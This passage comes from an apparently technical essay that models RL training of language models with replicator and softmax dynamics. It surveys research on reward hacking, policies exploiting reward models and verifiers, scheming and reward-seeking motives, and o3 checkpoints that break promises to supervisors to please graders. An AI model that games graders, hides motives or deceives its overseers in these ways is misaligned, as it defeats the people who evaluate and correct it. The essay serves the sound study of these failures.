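Hennes and colleagues compared NeuRD with softmax policy gradient by measuring how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best replies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 1,000 iterations, NeuRD's average policy moved closer to equilibrium in every phase, while softmax policy gradient levelled off. They also trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, and on the bidding game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of all the rewards twice during training. Across 40 random initializations per game, NeuRD approached equilibrium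 faster and ended closer to it in all three games.

The poker runs don't contradict the argument about retracing, because they included an entropy term that kept its sign when the rewards changed, and the networks learned from finite, noisy steps. NeuRD also did better in tabular Leduc poker with fixed rules, where a player's payoffs changed only because the opponent was learning.

### Reward models retrained on new samples

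These examples use a payoff schedule chosen in advance. When the reward depends on the policy, R_i(t) depends on the path that the equation is supposed to predict, so a forecast also needs a model of how the reward will respond to the policy.

A common example is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of human judges. In the first round, the policy's true score eventually collapsed below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distances, although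 most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The best method trained each reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from the original model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round's final checkpoint did not recover after exploiting the reward model, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. When preference data was sampled the same way, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round.

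Accumulated payoffs are a partial explanation. If a flawed reward model overrates a response by 1 for 5 units of time, and the replacement model scores that response only 0.2 below the alternatives, the replicator equation needs 25 units to cancel the accumulated error. Restarting removes it at once. Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy, which could delay recovery further because a policy with little variety rarely samples better responses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

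A retrained reward model can also have new flaws. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. The Qwen model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising.

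To the original 30,000 preference pairs, they then added about 15,000 that targeted the exploited behaviours, and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited this one too, mostly in different ways. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%, so accuracy did not indicate which behaviours would spread. The replicator equation could describe the growth of "Okay" given how much the reward model overrated it, but that is hard to know before the policy starts producing such replies.

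One paper's method changes the reward during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 responses and can propose a penalty for a suspicious pattern. If it does, a judge subtracts 0.5 from the reward of each response that shows the pattern. Under the replicator equation, such a penalty makes a pattern decline if the reward model overrates it by less than 0.5. With this method, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

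The penalties make a pattern's payoff depend on how common it is. A proposal needs evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts in the sample. If patterns appeared independently across responses, a pattern present in 5% of responses would meet this condition in about 47% of reviews, and one present in 1% would meet it in about 4%. Rare exploits can therefore grow unnoticed for a while. After a penalty, some less common patterns vanished within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. Under the replicator equation, a constant penalty would make them decline exponentially. The slower decline under the softmax flow better matches this persistence, although a judge that missed some cases would also produce it.

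### Verifiers that learn alongside the policy

Some methods update the reward model continuously instead of in rounds. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model at each training step. Its reward model compares a maths solution with a reference answer. With a frozen reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed around step 120, as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. Its average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 54.9% before training to 29.2% at the end (the paper prints 38.9%, which doesn't match the individual scores). With the updated reward model, the average rose to 58.0%.

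The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training. As in the counselling experiment, overall accuracy was a poor guide to the particular errors that a policy could exploit. The updates relied on a rule-based checker to identify correct solutions. Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, but the result was only half a point better than training on the checker alone, which reached 57.5% and needed no updates.

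With majority voting, the payoffs depend on the policy in a known way. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. In a large group of samples, the policy's most probable answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Under the replicator equation, that answer's probability therefore always rises toward 1, even if the answer is wrong. For example, if a wrong answer starts with probability 0.40 and the right one with 0.35, the right answer's probability falls toward 0.

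*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the consensus trap. In its run with a small Qwen model, the majority answer was right for about 70% of questions throughout training, but the share of individual responses that received the right reward fell from about 95% to 80%. The replicator equation explains both figures. The majority answer to each question stays the same, so the share of questions it gets right doesn't change. When the majority answer is wrong, scattered wrong answers initially receive the correct reward of 0, but they disappear as the policy concentrates on the majority answer. In the limit, the share of correct rewards would also fall to 70%.

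To escape the trap, Pan and colleagues trained the same model to check solutions and discarded questions whose majority answer failed this check. Reward accuracy then stayed above 90%, and the accuracy of the remaining majority answers rose from 75% to 88%. First-attempt accuracy on test questions was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting alone, depending on the model.

When the verifier is also trained, selection acts on its behavior too. *RL Tango* (2025) describes training a solver and a verifier in alternation, with the verifier rewarded for correct verdicts. Early on, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. If the solver is right 10% of the time, always answering "incorrect" gets an average reward of 0.90, while a verifier that judges 80% of both right and wrong solutions correctly gets only 0.80. Checking the solutions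 gets more reward once the solver's accuracy passes 20%, but by then the verifier may check so rarely that this behavior is slow to recover.

The remedy was to weight each verdict by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class (right or wrong). If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this changes the payoffs in the example to 0.95 for always answering "incorrect" and 1.01 for the honest verifier, so selection favours honest checking from the start. With this change, the solver's relative improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 25.5% on five maths benchmarks. The solver received rewards from an answer key throughout, so its progress never depended on the verifier alone.

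### A replicator model of biased judges

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, applies the replicator equation directly to RLHF. Two models compete for a judge's approval, and each gives either an aligned or a misaligned response. The table shows the first model's payoff, and the second model receives the rest of a total of 1:

| | Second model aligned | Second model misaligned |
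|---|---|---|
| First model aligned | a | 1 − ε |
| First model misaligned | ε | c |

Here ε is the judge's error rate when only one response is aligned, and a and c describe which model the judge prefers when both behave alike. With a neutral judge, a and c are close to 0.5. Giving aligned responses is then always the better strategy, and both models become aligned.

Mattsson also claims that if the judge strongly favours the second model, so that a and c are both below ε, training always settles with the first model misaligned and the second aligned. The payoffs don't support this. If ε = 0.10, a = c = 0.05 and the first model is misaligned, the second earns 0.90 by being aligned but 0.95 by being misaligned, so it becomes misaligned. The first model then does better by being aligned, the second becomes aligned too, and the first goes back to being misaligned. No pair of pure strategies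 is stable, and the replicator equation cycles forever. The claimed outcome is stable only if a is below ε and c is above it.

The conclusion still partly holds on average. Over a full cycle in this example, the first model is aligned only 6% of the time and the second 94%. But the result relies on the odd assumption that the judge favours the second model when the two behave alike, yet ignores this preference when they differ. RLHF also often compares two responses from the same model, so there is no second model to favour.

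### Self-play and cycling

The circling in Mattsson's model is typical of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that such a game has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use every action, and let v be the first player's payoff there. If x and y are the current policies and u is the first player's current average payoff, the replicator equation gives

d KL(x* ‖ x)/dt = u − v

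d KL(y* ‖ y)/dt = v − u

The player who is doing better than at equilibrium moves away from it exactly as fast as the other player approaches it, so their total distance from equilibrium stays constant and the policies never settle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result also holds for learning rules with other regularisers. If no equilibrium uses every action, the unused actions die out and the cycling continues among the rest. The policies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises.

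For a learner that starts with equal probabilities on K actions, average regret after time t is at most (log K)/t, whatever the opponent does. The average policies of two such learners therefore approach equilibrium while their current policies keep circling. This isn't true of every learning rule. Hennes and colleagues found that the average policy under the softmax flow did not converge to equilibrium in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors.

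With finite steps, the circles become outward spirals, because a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it. For exponential weights, each update increases the total distance by about η²/2 times the sum of the variances of the two players' payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1, the sum of the two policies' divergences from the even split grew from 0.036 to 1.202 in 2,000 steps, out of a maximum of about 2.2. Sampling noise doesn't prevent this. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that with fixed learning rates, players almost always use nearly deterministic strategies.

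The reward curve from self-play can hide whether a policy is improving, circling or spiralling outwards, because in a symmetric game two copies of a model each win about half the time in all three cases. Training a fresh opponent to beat the current policy is more informative, since the reward it earns shows how exploitable the policy is. If the policy is circling or spiralling outwards, the last checkpoint may be a poor choice. Using the average policy instead would mean picking a random checkpoint for each response, because averaging the checkpoints' weights generally gives a different policy.

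Self-play also arises in fine-tuning on human preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which a response's payoff is its chance of being preferred to an opponent's response, and the goal is to find an equilibrium policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single response is best, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the counselling experiment, the retrained reward model led mostly to new exploits rather than the return of old ones, so the experiment is not evidence of such cycles.

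A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can stop the cycling. In continuous time, any positive penalty weight β makes the policies spiral inwards. Finite steps add an outward drift, so β must be large enough to overcome it. For exponential weights in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, linearising near the equilibrium shows that β must exceed about η/6, where η is the step size. For η = 0.1, that is about 0.017.

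*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a related result for self-play policy gradient on preference games. The policies converge if the regularisation satisfies a stability condition, and may be unstable otherwise. This condition is unnecessary if an added outer loop repeatedly solves a game that penalises distance from the previous solution.

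## What is being selected: tokens, responses, strategies or motives?

The replicator equation does not specify what counts as a type. The examples so far have mostly treated whole responses as types, but researchers also apply the equation to strategies, modes of reasoning and motives. A strategy or a motive covers many responses, and the equation holds for such groups only under certain conditions.

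### When a group behaves like a single type

Let P be the total probability of a group of responses, and let R be the average reward of its members, weighted by their current probabilities. Adding up the replicator equation over the members gives

dP/dt = P (R − r̄)

This is the equation for a single response with R in place of the reward. Unlike the reward of a single response, R can change even when the answer key is fixed. The members' shares of the group follow their own replicator equation, so R rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards within the group, just as r̄ does for the whole population.

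If every member of a group earns the same reward, the reward variance within the group is zero and the group behaves exactly like a single type, so we can safely group different wordings of the same correct answer. A strategy that only sometimes succeeds does not behave like a single type, because its average reward rises as training favours its successful versions.

Under the softmax flow, a group's growth also depends on how its probability is spread among its members. Take several groups, and suppose that all the members of a group S share the same advantage A_S. Then

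dP_S/dt = P_S (P_S H_S A_S − Σ_T P_T² H_T A_T)

where the sum runs over all the groups. H_S is the concentration of group S: the sum of the squares of its members' shares within the group. It is 1 for a single response and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

Suppose two correct methods each have a probability of 0.35 and a single wrong response has 0.30. Under the replicator equation, the probability of each method grows at 0.105 per unit of time. Under the softmax flow, it grows at 0.045 for a method that always produces the same text and at 0.012 for one spread over ten wordings. Rad and colleagues avoid this dependence on the number of wordings by giving each mode of reasoning its own logit.

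Selection can also act on parts of a response separately. *Combinator Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues, 2026) models players who imitate successful traits one dimension at a time and then combine them into a new action, and contrasts this with replicator dynamics, in which players copy whole actions. The difference matters when the parts have to match. Suppose a proof can use either of two notations but is correct only if it uses the same one throughout. If the two notations are equally common, copying whole proofs keeps every proof correct, but choosing the notation for the beginning and the end independently would make half of them wrong. A language model chooses one token at a time, but each choice depends on the tokens before it, so the model can make later parts match earlier ones.

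### A strategy that falls behind and then wins

A group's initial average reward can be a poor guide to its future. Suppose that a strategy has half of the probability. Of its responses, 10% earn 0.9 and 90% earn 0.1, so its average reward is 0.18. A rival strategy has the other half and always earns 0.5. Under the replicator equation, the odds of the first strategy against its rival are

0.1 exp(0.4t) + 0.9 exp(−0.4t)

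The first term comes from the strategy's good responses and the second from its bad ones. The last column of the table shows a forecast that treats the strategy as a single type with a fixed reward of 0.18:

| Time | Strategy's average reward | Strategy's share | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.7 | 0.50 | 37.5% | 29% |
| 5.5 | 0.82 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 85% | 4% |

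The forecast of the winner is wrong. The strategy's share falls until its average reward reaches 0.5, then rises until the strategy dominates. With fixed rewards, the group that contains the best response always wins eventually, however low its initial average reward.

Under the softmax flow, the same strategy wins, but its share first falls much further. If each of the three kinds of response is a single response with its own logit, the strategy's share drops to 15% at about t = 26 and returns to 50% at about t = 52. Someone who compared the two strategies during training could easily conclude that the better one had failed.

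### From strategies to motives

AI safety researchers apply the idea of selection to motives because two models that behave identically in training can behave differently afterwards. The best-known version is the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025. Its types are "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI model that influence its behaviour. A motive is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions the AI model predicts will lead to a particular result.

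The behavioral selection model represents selection as a causal graph. In its main example, a coding model's actions affect how many tests pass and how a reward model scores the work. These determine the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions has after training. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it favours increase its later influence.

Several quite different motives are about equally fit by this standard. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families:

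- Fitness-seekers pursue influence over the model's later behaviour, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue a consequence of that influence, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour.

Redwood Research argues that which of these motives emerges depends on "implicit priors", such as a tendency of training to favour simple goals that apply everywhere. The replicator equation formalises this, because its solution has the form of Bayesian updating, with the starting odds between two motives as the prior and their rewards as the evidence. Motives that earn equal reward therefore keep their starting odds.

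According to a later clarification, the behavioral selection model leaves out the possibility that a capable AI reflects on its motives and revises them, or that copies of a model influence one another through shared memory. Either process could matter more than selection by reward, and the replicator equation includes neither.

### Reward-seeking and the number of environments

*Physics of RL* puts part of this picture into equations. It divides responses into those that reason about how to obtain reward and those that do not. Let s be the probability of the first kind, g its average reward and l the average reward of the second kind. The overall average is

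r̄ = s g + (1 − s) l

Each of s, g and l is the sigmoid of an adjustable score. Gradient ascent on r̄ moves the three scores at these rates:

score for s: s(1 − s)(g − l)

score for g: a s g(1 − g)

score for l: b (1 − s) l(1 − l)

The constants a and b are "learnabilities", which set how fast each skill improves relative to the first score. The last two lines distinguish this model from ordinary selection between two types, because the payoffs g and l rise with practice, and each skill gets practice in proportion to how often the model uses it.

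If reward-seeking starts out rare but earns more reward, it gains probability at first, while nearly all the practice goes to the ordinary skill. If the ordinary skill l overtakes the reward-seeking skill g before reward-seeking has become common, reward-seeking declines again. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can win on a single environment if it starts with a large lead in skill that the ordinary skill closes slowly, or if its skill improves much faster with practice.

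Training on many environments can change how fast each score moves, because learning in one can carry over to the others. Under the model's assumption that these transfers add up, a score moves 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast with N identical environments and a transfer of c between any two. If the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well and ordinary skills hardly transfer, adding environments speeds up the first score but not the third. Reward-seeking then wins above a critical number of environments. *Physics of RL* reports that this number, plotted against the starting probability of reward-seeking, forms a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

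The shape of this line depends on the learning rule. In the equations above, the score for a rare pattern changes at a rate proportional to s. With full transfer, the critical number therefore grows roughly as 1/s, a straight line on logarithmic axes, and lowering the starting probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by about 100. The replicator equation lacks the factor of s(1 − s) in the first line of those equations, so the critical number would grow only as log(1/s), and the same change would roughly double it. Someone who used the replicator equation would expect reward-seeking to take over with far less varied training.

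The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another, placing them at random points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions and making transfer weaker between distant points. The lines have similar slopes in each case. The simulations rescale the distances in each space to make the critical numbers match at one starting probability, so the slopes are informative but the critical numbers are not.

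These results depend on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must earn more reward on average at the start and transfer at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also assumes improving one skill does nothing for the other, which the author considers unrealistic. If ordinary skills also helped the responses that reason about reward, reward-seeking would win more easily.

### How much the starting point matters

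In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), Geodesic, an AI safety research group, starts from a mixture of motives. Motive k has weight w_k and produces response y with probability π_k(y). Its effective reward is

R_k = Σ_y π_k(y) r(y)

The average reward is then Σ_k w_k R_k. If the weights are a softmax of adjustable scores and each motive's behaviour is fixed, the weights follow the softmax flow with R_k as the rewards.

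One of Geodesic's examples has an ineffective motive, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned motives lead to identical behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Whichever of the two is more common at the start increases its lead during training, as one of two equally good answers does under the softmax flow. The training curves are the same whatever the initial split between them, so the curves don't indicate how the model will behave in new situations.

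In another example, the two good options earn different rewards. A faithful attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while a hack that fools the grader earns 1. From some starting points, the policy first learns to make faithful attempts and later switches to the hack.

The gap between the two stages can be very long. Suppose failed attempts start at 0.90, faithful ones at 0.09 and the hack at 0.01. Under the replicator equation, the hack overtakes faithful attempts after log(9)/0.2, or 11 units of time. Under the softmax flow, faithful attempts reach 93% by about t = 22, and the hack does not overtake them until about t = 1,800. A developer who stopped the run between those times would see a model that almost always made faithful attempts.

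Sampling makes this less dependable. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, some runs sampled the hack early by chance and learned it, even from starting points where the policy was still making faithful attempts at the end of the run under the exact flow.

### Can reward separate motives that act alike?

The most basic objection to selection of motives is that reward depends on behaviour, so two motives that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward. The mixture model gives an exact version of this. After a response y with advantage A, the policy gradient changes the score of motive k in proportion to

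A × [w_k π_k(y) / Σ_j w_j π_j(y) − w_k]

The fraction is the probability that motive k produced the response. If two motives give every response the same probability, their fractions are always in the same ratio as their weights, so no response is evidence for one over the other. Under the softmax flow, the motive that started with the larger weight then wins.

In a case from Redwood Research that fits current training well, one motive might aim at the reward for a whole episode and another only at the return that reinforces the current action. Language model training usually gives a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so the two motives favour the same actions.

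One reply is that motives rarely produce exactly the same behaviour. Deliberating about reward might help a model on unfamiliar tasks or waste effort on familiar ones. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might decline relative to a sincere one because a schemer sometimes defects and so is slightly less likely to produce the rewarded action. Under the replicator equation, though, small differences in reward act slowly. If one motive earns 0.01 less than another, its odds relative to the other take 100 units of time to fall by a factor of 2.7.

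Developers can also create situations where the motives lead to different actions. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. But training against models that fail such tests may favour motives that are harder to detect, including a motive to stay deployed even if that means less reward now.

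Another objection is that the toy models need starting probabilities, skills and transfers, which researchers have not measured for the motives of a large model. Even classifying a model's reasoning is difficult. OpenAI reported in 2026 that, by the end of one reinforcement learning run, a model's reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Geodesic also raises the possibility that several motives contribute to the same action, in which case no count of responses by motive would be correct.

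Gradient updates also change the patterns themselves. A mixture model with fixed components leaves this out, and *Physics of RL* includes it only as two skills that improve. The omission is more serious the more the components change during training, and experiments can measure that change.

### Training models with known components

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* built language models with components known in advance. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on example answers from two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the name shows which component produced it. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

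The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In a variant without labels, the components changed little. Alice answered science questions and Bob answered reading-comprehension questions. Before reinforcement learning, Bob's accuracy on reading comprehension was 34.3%, and the whole model scored 17.2%, as expected if Bob answered half the time. After training on reading comprehension, the model scored 34.3%. Using Bob more often would explain the whole gain, without any improvement in Bob's answers. This supports the mixture model, but the researchers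 had designed the components to be distinct and easy to switch between, and the runs were short.

The components need not have names. In another experiment, the model refused questions labelled A when it reasoned in Chinese and questions labelled B when it reasoned in English. Training on B, with a reward that had no term for language, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%. The share also rose from 40% to 95% on questions labelled A, where Chinese reasoning led to refusals, and accuracy on those questions fell from 55% to 11%.

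Both equations predict these winners. A larger experiment, with six labels and 20 components that each answered a different set of three labels, could distinguish the equations. After training on labels A, D and F, the model almost always used the one component that answered all three. Nine other components answered two of the three training labels. If all 20 start equally likely and are equally accurate, these nine start with a combined share of 45%. Before the winner takes over, that share should rise to about 60% under the replicator equation, but only to 51% under the softmax flow. The paper describes the winner's rise but does not report this combined share.

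An experiment on changing tasks is a more direct but weak test. Three components answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, which the last two components answer equally well. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between those two would stay at three to one, so the 2025 component could never exceed 75%. It reached 81%, which is more consistent with the softmax flow. However, the model's starting ratio may not have been exactly three to one, and the paper's evaluations took the most likely token at each step, which exaggerates the largest component's share.

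Further training on questions labelled 2026 raised the 2026 component to 96%. The model still refused every question labelled 2027, because none of its components answered them. Selection among existing components could not produce the behaviour the researchers would have wanted.

### Measuring a motive during a large training run

Researchers have to infer a model's motive from how its behaviour changes, unless they built the model from known components. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these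 preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

They first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a particular party. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

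| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

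*Physics of RL* predicts a change in this direction if reward-seeking helps a model earn reward, but this result does not test the equations. Sensitivity to a belief differs from the share of responses that a motive produces. Sensitivity could have risen through selection, or because the model came to understand better how graders work, which would let an unchanged motive affect more decisions. The study also follows a single run and does not measure the initial skill gap or vary the number of environments.

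Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. They also point out that a model can cheat from narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

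*Physics of RL* proposes a more controlled experiment on small language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward at a chosen rate and measure how much that reasoning helps in each environment. They would then train copies on different numbers of environments to check whether a lower starting rate requires more environments before reward-seeking takes over. If the required number rose about a hundredfold when the starting rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the result would favour the softmax form of the theoretical model over the replicator form.
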